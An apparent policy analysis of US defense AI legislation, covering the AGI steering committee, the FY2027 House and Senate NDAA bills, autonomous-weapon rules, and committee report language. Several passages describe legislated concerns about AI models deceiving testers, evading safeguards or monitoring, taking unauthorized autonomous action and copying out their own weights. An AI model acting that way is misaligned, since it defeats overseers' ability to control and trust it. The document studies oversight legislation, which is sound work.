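On 4 October, President Trump announced the leaders of a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's work on AI. CNN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026) lists among them Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who also has a seat on the steering committee by law. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, Hegseth is also a member, and the Force has 120 days to report to the President on subjects including AI risks, cybersecurity and standards for advanced models. If the 120 days began with the announcement, they end on 1 February 2027, one day after the steering committee's report is due.

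The two groups could help each other, since the White House would want a Pentagon analysis of advanced AI. They could also compete for the same officials' time, in which case the group that answers to the President would likely get it. Neither news report mentions the steering committee. The groups also use different terms, since the administration now prefers "super intelligence" and the statute refers to AGI.

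### A push to plan, or a box to tick

Americans for Responsible Innovation is the most hopeful about section 1535. It argues that the section gives the Pentagon a high-level body for governing powerful AI before such AI exists, and predicts that the United States "will be prepared for the AGI moment". A temporary committee can't guarantee that, but there is a strong argument for trying.

RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence and National Security* (2025), an interview with the research organization's Jim Mitre, makes that argument. Mitre helped the Pentagon set up the CDAO's office and later wrote a paper with Joel Predd on the national security problems that AGI would create. They did not try to predict whether or when AGI would arrive, but argued that its consequences would be so large that the government should prepare anyway. Mitre worried that the government would "stumble into that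 world". Section 1535 follows the same approach and calls for forecasts over several time horizons and a policy written in advance.

Mitre also warned against concentrating on one problem at the expense of the others. A crash program to build AGI might keep the United States ahead but push China into a race, and a moratorium might reduce the danger of a rogue system but let China take the lead. The committee's duties cover several of these concerns, including adversaries' progress, misuse and human control. They don't include the risk that American efforts could make the rivalry less stable, and a committee of defense officials may not raise it unprompted.

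Basumallik and colleagues see the committee as a possible "forcing function". Pentagon programs compete fiercely for money and leaders' attention, and a duty to report to Congress strengthens the case for giving advanced AI both. They note that the department has used similar committees to spur action on software modernization and autonomous systems. Having the comptroller on the committee helps, since someone who understands the budget will hear what the planning would cost.

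They also explain how the committee could fail. The law requires very little beyond a report and meetings every three months. Even if the department set up the committee on time, it might meet only three or four times before the report is due, and fewer if the department was late. With no dedicated staff or budget, the members will be tempted to hand the work to subordinates, who could write a report that satisfies Congress while postponing the hard disagreements. Section 1535 does not require the members to attend in person.

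The sceptical reading fits the public evidence better so far. Congress gave the committee a broad mandate but no resources, there is no public sign of the committee's work, and the members who have spoken publicly have emphasized speed. But this evidence is weak, because a committee working well on classified questions might look much the same from outside. The January report will be the first good evidence of which reading is right. A report written as a formality would probably list the technologies named in the statute and promise further study. A serious one would specify when a commander must be able to override an AI system, explain which systems the new policy covers, and estimate the cost of the staff and computing power it requires. Whether it includes that estimate will be especially informative, since the committee itself received no funding.

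After the report, the committee has 11 more months, with no further product due, before it sunsets on 31 December 2027. Basumallik and colleagues think this period could matter more than the report, because the members could use it to update their policy and spread it through the department. They expect Congress will have to push for this with letters, hearings and requests for briefings. The months after January are also the only time when the committee could persuade the Secretary to adopt its policy while its members are still legally required to meet.

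## What would the FY2027 bills do?

Congress had not enacted an FY2027 act by 4 December 2026, and negotiators had not published a compromise text. The House bill, H.R. 8800, and the Senate bill, S. 4784, could still change or fail. The Senate bill appears to go further on AI. It would require large AI companies to report dangerous behavior by their models and would write rules for autonomous weapons into permanent law.

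### Where the bills stand

The House Armed Services Committee released its bill on 26 May, according to MeriTalk's *House Unveils $1.15 Trillion Defense Bill for Fiscal 2027*, and approved it on 4 June. Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026) describes "politically charged debates" about the Iran war before the vote. The full House passed the bill on 22 July, almost along party lines. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports a vote of 219 to 206, while the Congressional Research Service reports 216 to 212.

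The Senate committee's chair, Roger Wicker, reported its bill, *Senate Bill 4784* (U.S. Senate, 2026), on 15 June. The Senate's vote to begin debate failed on 14 July, when the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, cited military action against Iran and the size of the budget. The full Senate has therefore not debated or amended the AI sections, and its negotiators have only the committee's bill to work from.

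In the November elections, Democrats won both chambers of the Congress that convenes in January. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (17 November 2026) lists total defense spending as the hardest point in the talks, followed by Iran. Neither dispute is about AI, but the AI sections cannot pass without the rest of the bill. If this Congress ends without enacting an NDAA, both bills expire and the next Congress must start again under new committee leaders. Defense Daily reports that Mike Rogers will not seek a waiver to remain the top Republican on the House committee.

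### Who would have to report an AI incident

The House bill would create a program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. According to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*, the program would identify, track, analyze and fix problems that arise when the department develops, tests, buys, deploys or operates AI. In the ordinary sense of those terms, a chatbot giving a maintenance crew dangerous instructions would be an incident, and a flaw that lets users get around its safeguards would be a vulnerability. MeriTalk's summaries describe a program within the department, but they do not name the office that would receive reports or mention a duty on vendors.

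Section 1634 of S. 4784 would put the duty on companies. It would cover a contractor that has, or is seeking, at least $100 million in Pentagon AI contracts if the contractor also spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous three years. It would also cover a contractor that meets the same $100 million threshold and uses a model from a developer that spent that much. A covered software firm that builds a planning tool on another company's frontier model would have to get the information from that company.

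The heading of section 1634 refers to "insider threat reporting", but the required reports cover much more:

- the company's rules for vetting staff, controlling access to model weights, and preventing theft and sabotage;
- known or suspected security incidents, including espionage, poisoned training data and serious vulnerabilities;
- the defense-related abilities and misuse risks of its most powerful models;
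- "materially concerning model behavior", which includes greater skill at cyber offense, evasion of safeguards, deception and "unauthorized autonomous action".

A company would submit this information with its bid and certify every 90 days that it was still accurate. If it learned of an "acute national security risk", it would have 72 hours to notify the Secretary of Defense. The Secretary would then alert the CDAO, Cyber Command, the NSA's AI Security Center and others, and would have seven days to notify the Armed Services Committees.

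The clause on model behavior covers behavior that could materially affect national security, even in models the Pentagon has not bought. Read literally, it would require a company to report that an unreleased model had deceived its testers if the consequences were serious enough. The security rules in section 1513 of the FY2026 act probably don't apply to such a model.

Much would depend on the regulations, which the Secretary would have 180 days to write. The bill doesn't define "acute", and it sets no penalty in this section for failing to report. It also doesn't require anyone to pause a model after a report. Its guidance on reducing insider threats is voluntary.

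### What the Senate took from S. 4656

On 2 June, about a week before the Senate committee finished its work, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand of New York introduced S. 4656, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026). The bill defines a frontier model as a general-purpose, foundation or other large-scale model that the Secretary designates as having "significant national security relevance" because of its scale, capability, operational use or potential for misuse. The definition has no numerical threshold.

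The bill also defines a "covered incident", and parts of that definition are nearly identical to section 1634.

| Point | S. 4656 | S. 4784, section 1634 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Those that develop or provide a frontier model for the Pentagon | Those above the contract and research spending thresholds, or using such a developer's model |
| Tampering with data and safeguards | Nine kinds of target, from training data to update mechanisms | The same nine, in the same order |
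| Cyber offense, evasion, deception, unauthorized autonomous action | Included | Included |
| A model trying to copy out its own weights | Included by name | Not named, but could be "unauthorized autonomous action" |
| Abilities related to chemical or biological weapons | Included | Not named here; section 1654 deals with biology |
| Automated research toward more powerful AI | Included | Not named |
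| Behavior the company has already disclosed | Not an incident | No exception |

The matching lists are too long and specific to be a coincidence. Either the committee used Gillibrand's text or both drew on a common draft. Part of S. 4656 therefore very probably entered S. 4784, but her definition of a frontier model did not. S. 4784 instead uses a spending threshold, which is easier to check because it doesn't depend on a designation. However, the threshold would miss a small laboratory with an unusually capable model, unless a larger developer controlled the laboratory.

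The most significant omission for advanced AI is automated AI research. Senator Banks asked the Pentagon in March to study whether AI could speed up its own development. If a company found that a model could do much of its research staff's work, section 1634 might still require the company to report this as a defense-relevant capability, but the bill does not list it explicitly.

S. 4656 would also require a senior official, at least an under secretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, to approve in writing any "high-consequence" use of AI before deployment. These uses include support for lethal targeting, cyber operations with effects outside the Pentagon's own networks, and autonomous weapons. Congress would normally receive 15 days' notice before the first deployment in each category, but in extraordinary circumstances the Secretary could give notice up to 48 hours afterward. The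 AI sections of S. 4784 contain no equivalent advance-notice requirement.

### Agents, competition and attacks on AI

Two sections of S. 4784 deal with AI agents, systems that plan and carry out a series of steps with little human help. Section 1641 would require the CDAO to build a shared "ecosystem" for using agents "at scale and speed" across the department. The ecosystem would include a searchable registry of approved agents, rules on who may build or change them, and monitoring from development to retirement. A roadmap would be due by 15 January 2028.

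Section 1642 would require security standards for AI agents by 15 December 2027. The standards would specify what an agent may do, which data it may use, and when officials may revoke its permissions. They would also cover how to detect and contain an "unauthorized action by an agent", whether or not an outsider caused it. They would bind the whole department, and the military departments would have until 15 March 2028 to issue their own instructions.

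The two sections define agents differently. Section 1641 includes "semi-autonomous" planning, while section 1642 covers systems that plan, decide and act "autonomously". An agent that asks for approval at each major step could arguably belong in the section 1641 registry but fall outside the section 1642 security standards. Negotiators could fix this by using one definition.

Section 1637 would require competition whenever the Pentagon buys AI applications, foundation models, cloud services or advanced computing. The Pentagon would have to include protection against "vendor lock-in" and give priority to technology that works across several vendors, unless giving that priority was infeasible or dangerous. Vendors could not use government data to improve their commercial products without express permission, and violations could lead to fines or contract termination. The Pentagon would publish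 yearly reports on market concentration from January 2028.

The section defines a foundation model as one that generally uses self-supervision (learning from data without human labels), has at least one billion parameters, and applies across a wide range of contexts. Unlike the FY2024 definition, this one has a size threshold, but it is low by current standards.

Section 1646 would require the CDAO to add more models to GenAI.mil, especially from small businesses, and to brief Congress each year on planned additions and removals. If the plan changed, the CDAO would have 30 days to explain why.

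The House bill would instead create a "rapid deployment framework" to speed up security approval and deployment of AI models on the department's platforms. The contrast fits a wider pattern described in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026), a comparison for War on the Rocks that finds the House more consistently favorable to industry and the Senate "more rigid" at times. But the Senate also wants agents deployed quickly, and the House also wants an incident program, so both bills pursue speed and safety.

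Section 1645 covers "adversarial artificial intelligence", which the bill defines as techniques for manipulating, deceiving or exploiting AI systems. The term does not mean AI that an adversary owns. The Secretary would name a senior official by 1 March 2027 to lead the defense against such attacks, and a strategy would be due by 15 January 2028. Annual briefings would address whether the department can monitor its working systems in real time for manipulation, malfunction "or other unintended behavior".

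Section 1636 covers the use of AI for attack and defense. It would require a strategy within 180 days for advanced systems, including frontier models, that can find and exploit software flaws. The strategy would have to consider whether officials can still decide what to do about a newly found flaw when they have almost no time. It would also have to include plans for weapons and older systems that are hard to patch.

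### Foreign models and dangerous biology

Section 1651 would expand the FY2026 ban on DeepSeek to ten more Chinese developers: Baidu, Zhipu AI, Moonshot AI, 01.AI, MiniMax, Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei, ByteDance and Xiaomi. The Secretary would also have to issue guidance on a wider group of companies, rather than just consider issuing it. Contractors would have 90 days to adjust to that guidance.

The new ban would also cover "derivative" models, meaning those made in whole or in material part from a banned model, including by fine-tuning, merging or distillation (training a model on another model's outputs). This would settle much of the doubt about American products built on Chinese weights. For example, an American start-up would need a waiver to supply the Pentagon with a model it had adapted from one of Alibaba's.

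Officials would need to know a model's lineage to enforce that rule. Section 1652 could give them this information through a "functional bill of materials", a machine-readable list of what an AI system contains. Vendors would have to disclose each model's origin and lineage, the source and country of origin of its training data, the safeguards, and what any agents can read, write or execute. Without such a list, the Pentagon could not sign or renew a contract for goods or services that use AI. The section has no minimum contract size, so it would cover the cyber model with 60 users that falls outside the FY2026 act's mandatory assessment. Frontier developers usually treat details of their training data as trade secrets, so they would have a strong reason to oppose the disclosure requirement.

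Section 1650 would require AI vendors to cite sources in the text and images their systems produce for the Pentagon and to flag any foreign propaganda source. A system that searches documents can cite what it retrieved, but a language model answering from its training usually has no record of which documents shaped the answer, so the rule may be impossible to follow in full. The CDAO would set a threshold for how much influence a source must have before the rule applies, and how workable the rule is would depend on that threshold.

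Section 1654 would require tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, which the earlier acts do not. The Secretary would write an evaluation framework that includes attempts by qualified experts to misuse the model, and would consider the risk of stolen weights. Starting eighteen months after issuing guidance, the Pentagon could buy or renew a covered model only if it had gone through this testing and received suitable safeguards.

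The guidance would be due 180 days after enactment, so the condition would start about two years after enactment. It would apply only to models the Secretary designates, and the bill sets no deadline for designating any. The Secretary could also waive it for urgent or overriding national security needs, but would have to notify the defense committees within 30 days. The condition is still much stronger than the FY2026 framework, which requires no such test.

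### Directive 3000.09 and the rules for autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, does not ban weapons that select and engage targets without further human action. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander might exercise that judgment before launch, for example by sending a drone to attack radar stations in a particular area for half an hour, without anyone having to approve each strike.

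Section 1061 of the FY2026 act requires written notice to Congress within 30 days after the deputy secretary waives the directive's reviews of a weapon. It does not give Congress the power to block the waiver.

Section 1647 of S. 4784 would add a review process like the directive's to title 10 of the US Code, the permanent body of military law.

| Point | Directive 3000.09 | Section 1647 |
|---|---|---|
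| Who can change it | The Pentagon, with a briefing to Congress within 30 days | Congress |
| Review before development | Under secretaries for policy and research, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Under secretary for research, or someone the Secretary designates, after consulting the vice chairman |
| Review before fielding | Under secretaries for policy and acquisition, and the vice chairman | The same reviewer as before development |
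| Urgent cases | The deputy secretary may waive the reviews, with notice to Congress | No waiver clause, but nothing in the section may prevent rapid deployment in a crisis or war |

The Senate version would require fewer senior officials to agree and sets no minimum rank for the Secretary's designee. Its clause on crises and wars could also serve as an unwritten waiver. A department that relied on the clause might argue that it had waived nothing and so did not have to notify Congress under section 1061.

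Section 1647 is stricter in other ways. An approval would last three years, after which the weapon would need another review. The Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation would have to ensure realistic testing, including for "unanticipated emergent behavior". The department would keep a central record of failures and near misses, modeled on aviation safety reporting. Operators could report concerns without fear of reprisal. The rules would also cover AI that helps validate a target or decide whether to attack it, even if a person fires the weapon.

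The bill defines two levels of human judgment by how dangerous a weapon's failure would be. Level 1 covers weapons whose failure would pose little or no danger to human life or safety, and Level 2 covers those whose failure would pose moderate to high danger. Level 2 weapons must undergo the full list of tests. The levels help decide how much testing a weapon needs, but they do not specify how much control a person must have, for which Congress requested a Pentagon framework in the FY2025 act.

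The section is also inconsistent about whether operators must be able to stop a weapon. One clause requires that they be able to deactivate a system that behaves illegally or in an unintended way. Another requires that they be able to intervene only as far as practicable and "when appropriate given system design". A manufacturer could rely on the second clause to justify a drone that loses contact with its operator after launch. The review process would exempt several kinds of system, including some missile defenses, mines, unarmed platforms and non-lethal cyber tools.

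Section 1653 would require the Secretary to issue regulations within 180 days that keep a human chain of command responsible for every use of force. Weapons with AI functions would have to comply with Directive 3000.09 "or any successor directive", so the Pentagon could change this requirement by changing its own policy. Training would have to address automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily.

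MeriTalk's account of the House-passed bill does not mention rules on autonomous weapons. A short news summary is weak evidence about such a long bill, but the omission suggests that sections 1647 and 1653 would depend on the Senate's negotiators to stay in the final bill. The Senate bill would also authorize a separate combatant command for autonomous systems, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*, so the committee evidently expects the military to use many more of them.

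### The Anthropic dispute and the June memorandum

In a February 2026 dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic wanted to keep barring the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to be free to use them for any lawful purpose. The dispute raised the question of whether Congress, the Pentagon or a vendor should set such limits.

S. 4784 contains an answer, although none of sections 1634 to 1654 names Anthropic. Section 1647 would prohibit the Secretary from using AI in three ways, except as another statute provides:

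- for the decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon;
- for monitoring or profiling people in the United States in ways the Constitution does not otherwise permit;
- for lethal force by an autonomous weapon without appropriate levels of human judgment.

The second and third items cover the same subjects as Anthropic's limits, so the dispute very likely influenced them, but they would give the company less than it wanted. The surveillance ban exempts activities that comply with applicable law, so it would add little to existing law. Autonomous weapons would remain legal if the department judged the level of human control appropriate.

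Another clause may also weaken the surveillance ban by limiting the requirements of section 1647 to lethal autonomous weapons and AI used in lethal targeting. A system that only compiles profiles of Americans is neither, so the Pentagon could argue that the ban doesn't apply to it. The nuclear ban is stronger than the FY2025 policy statement because it uses "may not", but it leaves the same gap for AI-generated warnings.

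The dispute may also have influenced the competition rules, since a department with several suppliers can more easily refuse one company's terms. But concern about lock-in predates the dispute. In the FY2026 act, Congress had already told the intelligence agencies to reduce their dependence on single vendors.

National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which President Trump issued on 5 June, had less time to influence the bills. The House committee voted on 4 June. Its rapid deployment framework, like the memorandum, aims to bring in commercial models quickly, but the memorandum cannot have prompted it because the framework had been public since 26 May. Gillibrand's bill came three days before the memorandum. The Senate committee voted the week after the memorandum, so its members could have responded to it in their last sessions.

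The memorandum matters more to the negotiations because it also ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 and review it every year. If Congress enacts section 1647, later updates to the directive will have to comply with it. If negotiators drop section 1647 and keep only section 1653, the administration will still be largely free to redefine human judgment.

### AGI, superintelligence and loss of control

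The terms "artificial general intelligence", "superintelligence" and "loss of control" do not appear in sections 1634 to 1654 of S. 4784 or in any of the bill's section headings. No heading suggests an extension of the AI Futures Steering Committee. The clearest attempt to add an AGI provision in the House was Pat Harrigan's floor amendment for an AGI preparedness program. MeriTalk's account of the bill that passed does not mention the amendment.

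The Senate bill describes several things that people mean by loss of control. Section 1634 would require companies to report deception, unauthorized autonomous action and acute risks from "misalignment". Section 1655 would order prototypes of highly secure AI data centers, without setting a funding amount. Their designers would have to address autonomous systems that might "evade monitoring, or exfiltrate sensitive assets". The section treats the system inside the data center as a possible attacker, alongside foreign states.

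## What do committee reports say that the statutes do not?

When one of the Armed Services Committees sends its defense bill to the full House or Senate, it files a report that explains the bill and gives the Department of Defense further instructions. The House committee has used these reports to ask how the department chose its frontier AI suppliers, whether AI agents improve war plans, and what the department has done about AI duties that Congress enacted as early as 2019. The AI sections of the acts do not cover supplier selection or the use of agents in war planning.

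### Why a report does not bind the Pentagon

A committee report is not law, because the two chambers do not pass it and the President does not sign it. In 1985, the Indian Health Service closed a program for disabled Native American children in the Southwest so that it could use the staff nationwide. Committee reports had mentioned the program, but no statute had. In *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993), the Supreme Court held unanimously that the choice was the agency's to make. It wrote that statements in committee reports about how an agency should spend its money "do not establish any legal requirements" on the agency.

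That phrase comes from a 1975 decision by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office, in a dispute over a Navy fighter. Negotiators on the defense spending bill had directed the Navy in their report to adapt whichever plane the Air Force picked. The Air Force picked the F-16, but the Navy chose the F/A-18. A losing contractor protested, and the Office found that the report did not legally bind the Navy.

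An agency that ignores a report still risks what the Court called "grave political consequences". For the Pentagon, these would come from the committees that authorize its programs every year. The Senate committee also considers nominees for the Pentagon's senior posts.

The committees can also try to restrict funding. The House Armed Services Committee's *Chairman's Mark En Bloc #4* (2025), a package of amendments to the FY2026 bill, lists a proposal by Representative Sara Jacobs of California that would withhold 10 percent of the Pentagon policy office's travel budget until the Secretary certified that the department had delivered certain military orders that Congress had demanded in the FY2025 act.

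Most directive items state what the committee has noticed or is worried about, direct a named official to deliver a briefing or report by a certain date, and list what it must contain. Some of these briefings and reports go only to the House committee, and others go to all the congressional defense committees.

Report requests do not always get satisfactory answers. In the cyber subcommittee's draft of *H.R. 3838*, the FY2026 bill, the House Armed Services Committee said it had already asked the Navy about a cybersecurity pilot in Guam and was "unsatisfied with responses to date". It asked again, with a deadline of 1 April 2026. Statutory requirements do not always get a satisfactory response either. Section 1522 of the FY2022 act required the Army, Navy and Air Force to find and eliminate software they no longer needed. More than three years later, the committee wrote in the same draft that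 they "appear disinterested in the issue" and used a report item to demand an account.

### Joint explanatory statements

The negotiators who settle the final act also write a statement. For FY2025, it appeared in the Congressional Record on 10 December 2024, the day before the House voted, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2025 NDAA*. Leaders of both committees endorse the statement, so the Pentagon has more reason to follow it than a report from one committee. Negotiators can also use it to soften a proposal, for example by dropping a section that would have ordered a plan and directing the department to give a briefing on the same subject instead.

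Congress occasionally gives this kind of text a special status in law. The FY2023 act, which had no formal conference, provides that the leaders' statement has the same effect as one from a conference committee. This does not make the statement's contents law, which would require stronger wording. The yearly defense appropriations acts use such wording for tables of project amounts, which the department must follow as if they were printed in the act. The intelligence authorization acts similarly refer to a classified schedule of amounts. These exceptions deal mainly with money, and an ordinary request for a briefing on AI has no such legal backing.

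### Where the new terms appear

The evidence is mixed on whether committee reports adopt new AI terms before statutes do, even though a committee can add a new subject to its report without persuading the other chamber. The table compares when four terms entered statute with the House report language for FY2026 and FY2027.

| Term | In an enacted NDAA | In House report language, FY2026 and FY2027 |
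|---|---|---|
| Generative AI | 22 December 2023 | Not in the cyber subcommittee's items for either year, apart from the name GenAI.mil |
| Large language model | 22 December 2023 | Not in the cyber subcommittee's items for either year |
| Frontier AI | 18 December 2025, as "frontier models" in section 1535 | In an item by Jacobs, 15 July 2025 |
| Artificial general intelligence | 18 December 2025, in section 1535 | Not in the cyber subcommittee's items for either year |

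Only "frontier" appeared in the expected order, first in a report and five months later in law. The subcommittee's drafts don't cover everything, because members add items at markup, as Jacobs did, and other subcommittees write their own drafts. They also don't show whether a report for an earlier year used "generative AI" or "large language model" before the law did. If one did so in response to ChatGPT, it was only months earlier, because the first NDAA reports written after ChatGPT's release came out in the summer of 2023 and both terms became law that December.

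A subject missing from the subcommittee's report items may still be covered in the bill. The FY2026 draft has no report item on generative AI, but its bill text has a section on it that would have authorized up to 12 projects. The House bill also already had a section on studying advanced AI, so members had little need for a report item on AGI.

The table lists the main AI items in the House Armed Services Committee's report language for the two years. All the FY2027 items are in the cyber subcommittee's May 2026 draft of *H.R. 8800*.

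| Bill | Subject | What the committee wanted | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| FY2026 | Frontier AI contracts | A briefing on how the Pentagon chose its vendors | 1 January 2026 |
| FY2026 | AI in Army contracting | A briefing on the tools, their savings and their effects on cybersecurity | 1 February 2026 |
| FY2026 | AI infrastructure | A report on four duties already in law | 1 March 2026 |
| FY2027 | Financial audits | A report on using AI to check transactions continuously | 1 December 2026 |
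| FY2027 | Project Thunderforge | A report on AI agents in war planning | 1 March 2027 |
| FY2027 | Cloud computing | A report on, among other things, how easily GenAI.mil's data and AI could move between cloud providers | 1 March 2027 |
| FY2027 | Strategy for AI agents | A briefing on results, priority uses and barriers | 31 March 2027 |
| FY2027 | AI without a network connection | A report on choosing and fielding such systems | 31 March 2027 |
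| FY2027 | Software for autonomous weapons | A briefing on how to increase competition | 30 June 2027 |

Report language is harder to follow in the Senate, but it matters more there. According to the Congressional Research Service, the full Senate committee and six of its seven subcommittees marked up the FY2026 bill in closed session. The committee's report is therefore the main official explanation of what senators wanted. *Senate authorizers tell DOD to plan better to leverage AI* (Maher, 2025), a trade press account, reports that the committee used it to ask for guidance on the Pentagon's many data and AI projects. The committee had also used report language in FY2021 to address the National Security Commission's proposal on the rank of the JAIC director.

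### Jacobs's question about the frontier AI contracts

On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office announced awards to developers of frontier AI. According to MeriTalk, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI received AI contracts that summer. The House committee marked up its FY2026 bill on 15 July. That afternoon, committee staff created a cover list for one package of amendments, which included an item by Jacobs on "Department of Defense Frontier-AI Contract Awards".

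The item first notes that the department had issued a contract worth up to $200 million to several vendors for "agentic AI workflows". It then directs the Secretary of Defense, with the under secretary for acquisition, to brief the House committee by 1 January 2026 on five subjects:

1. the acquisition strategy, the type of contract or agreement, the legal authorities behind it, and any exceptions to the usual rules;
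2. the method for choosing the vendors, with every evaluation factor and its weight;
3. the metrics and scores for technical merit, price, security and "responsible-AI considerations", including any minimum standards;
4. any protests by losing bidders, and how they ended;
5. lessons for later purchases of advanced AI.

The third subject is the most probing, because the committee would have learned from an honest answer whether safety had affected which companies won and whether a company could have failed on safety grounds. Congress later ordered a general framework for assessing AI models in section 1533 of the FY2026 act, but it isn't due until 1 June 2027, 17 months after Jacobs's briefing.

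The item also shows signs of haste. The committee's cover list describes it as a request for a report, but the text calls for a briefing. The text also describes a single contract shared by several companies, whereas Anthropic announced its award as a two-year prototype agreement with its own $200 million ceiling. The difference matters because prototype agreements are exempt from many ordinary federal contracting rules, including much of the protest process. Jacobs's first question would have brought out the correct facts, so the mistake probably did little harm. But staff wrote the sentence about the contract within about a day of the news, which makes it a poor source for what the Pentagon signed.

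The consultancy ML Strategies (2025) calls the item a "provision" and reports that the committee adopted it. The word "provision" could mislead a client, because the item is report language and never became part of the bill. There is no public record of whether the department gave the briefing, and the committee has no duty to publish one.

Jacobs's five subjects did not include the limits the vendors had placed on use, which were the issue in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon seven months later. The department might have mentioned these limits in response to a question about "contracting instruments", but it could have answered fully without doing so.

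Six weeks after the markup, another House Democrat proposed a ban on one of the same vendors. Ocasio-Cortez (2025), in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–8*, sought to bar the Pentagon from spending FY2026 money on contracts with xAI and to make the Secretary end any existing ones on the day the act became law. Her amendment did not become law. A ban needed majorities in both chambers and the President's signature, whereas Jacobs needed only her own committee's agreement to ask a question.

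In June 2026, Jacobs also proposed a law requiring every Pentagon report or briefing to Congress to disclose whether and how officials had used generative AI to prepare it (Jacobs, 2026, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*). Report language would have been a poor fit because a House committee can attach such a condition to its own requests but can't set a standing rule for everything the Pentagon sends to the Senate. The proposal also shows a new weakness in report items, since a committee that asks for the department's judgment about AI may receive a document that AI wrote.

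### Agents in war planning

In the FY2027 items, the committee comes closest to addressing very advanced AI when it discusses AI agents. The more ambitious of the two main items concerns Project Thunderforge, in which the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, uses agents to help officers plan operations. The committee "supports" the effort and encourages the department to use commercial software where possible. It directs the Secretary to send the defense committees an evaluation by 1 March 2027, with input from every participating combatant command.

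The report must assess how the program affects the speed and quality of planning. It must also assess whether the agents can find "non-obvious strategies" or hidden constraints by analyzing large numbers of simulations, and whether they can change simulated plans directly and test new strategies "without manual configuration". The department must also explain how it would move the program out of the prototype stage, fund it and spread it across the military.

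The committee asked demanding questions about capability, but it did not ask how officers would check a strategy the agents proposed, or how often the agents were wrong. An AI system that finds a strategy the planners had missed could be very valuable, and it would also be hard for a commander to check, since the reasoning may rest on thousands of simulated battles that nobody has watched. The committee mentions "responsible human-machine teaming" once, in the sentence that encourages the department to go faster.

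The companion item requests a briefing from the CDAO by 31 March 2027 on the department's strategy for agents. The briefing must identify priority uses in areas that include command and control, intelligence and "fires" (attacks with weapons such as artillery and missiles). It must also list at least five current efforts and any barriers to rapid deployment. The item mentions security in a question about which kind of cloud computing to use.

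For FY2027, the House committee put its main AI safeguards in the bill and much of its enthusiasm for agents in the report language, so someone who read only these report items would conclude that it wanted agents quickly and had few worries about them. Section 1501 of the bill would create the program for reporting AI incidents. Section 1513 would order the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09, which covers autonomous weapons, and related policies, with requirements for approval, testing and human involvement in AI that influences decisions to use force. The House draft would leave these rules in Pentagon policy, whereas the Senate's section 1647 would write many of them into permanent law.

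The agent items have produced no results yet because the answers are due in 2027. The U.S. House of Representatives' *H. R. 8800* (2026) records that the committee filed its final report, number 119-698, on 15 June 2026. The items have never had legal force, so their legal status would not change if the bill died. Their political weight could change, though, because a new Congress convenes in January 2027, before the answers are due, and its committee leaders may want to ask different questions.

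No known committee item in either year's cyber draft is about AGI itself. On 27 March 2026, With Honor sent the Senate committee a list of 20 proposed provisions, two of them on AGI. Those two would have become law or amended existing duties, and neither shows that the committee wanted an item on AGI in its report.

### From statute to report

In the best-documented links between an AI item in these drafts and a section of law, the committee used the report to ask about something Congress had already enacted. Committees surely also follow the familiar sequence of trying out an idea in a report, learning from the Pentagon's answer and then putting it into law, but the AI items in these drafts don't provide a clear case of it.

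One example concerns the National Security and Defense Artificial Intelligence Institute. Bill Sponsor lists the provision as section 219 of the House's FY2026 bill, which the committee reported on 19 August 2025. Congress enacted the provision that December as section 224 of the final act. At the June 2026 markup, Representative Ronny Jackson of Texas proposed an item for the committee's FY2027 report. The House Armed Services Committee describes the item as directing a report on the Defense Department's plan to establish the institute "consistent with Section 224".

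The committee's item on AI infrastructure does this for four older duties at once. It notes that Congress had ordered "a range of efforts" over several years and complains that adoption "has not matched the scale of the challenge". By 1 March 2026 the CDAO had to report on the status of these:

- the repositories of data for training AI;
- a working group and plan for digital infrastructure;
- a plan for managing staff with software and digital skills;
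- an AI education strategy.

The last two come from the FY2020 act, which became law in December 2019.

The data repositories have the longest legislative record. Congress authorized an optional pilot program for them in the FY2022 act, made them mandatory a year later and pressed the Secretary about them again in the FY2024 act. In the summer of 2025, the House committee was still asking for their status. The statutes show that Congress kept returning to the subject, and the report item adds the committee's view that the department was adopting AI too slowly.

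Five months after the House committee wrote this item, Congress used the FY2026 act to put the same CDAO in charge of the model assessment team and the sandbox task force, and to give it a seat on the AI Futures Steering Committee. The House committee's own draft gave it reason to doubt that the office would finish this work on time.

### Reports and statutes as evidence

Jacobs's item shows that at least one member of the House committee knew about the frontier AI awards within a day and wanted to know whether responsible AI had been a factor in them. It is weaker evidence of the committee's views, because members adopted it in a package of 39 items that also included limits on retiring A-10 aircraft, cybersecurity for the Panama Canal and the expansion of a military credit card. A member who voted for the package might have cared only about the aircraft. The package also included a request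 from John Garamendi, another California Democrat, for a report on how AI might affect escalation in nuclear operations, a subject that goes beyond the policy in section 1638 of the FY2025 act. His request is likewise better evidence of his own concern than of the committee's.

Reports are also useful because language is easy to add to them. A member of the minority party can raise a subject years before there is support for legislation on it, and the text keeps its original wording because the other chamber doesn't have to agree to it. A report is often a better source than the statute for learning when an idea first came up or why a committee was dissatisfied with the Pentagon.

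A statute must pass through more stages of negotiation and approval than a committee report. Before Congress enacted section 1535, negotiators gave it a broader subject than Senator Rounds had proposed and removed his definition of AGI. The enacted text is strong evidence of what both chambers would accept and the President would sign, but weaker evidence of what anyone most wanted, because negotiators seldom explain why they removed wording. If a report item and a statute differ on how urgent a subject is, the statute is the better guide to what Congress as a whole was willing to require.

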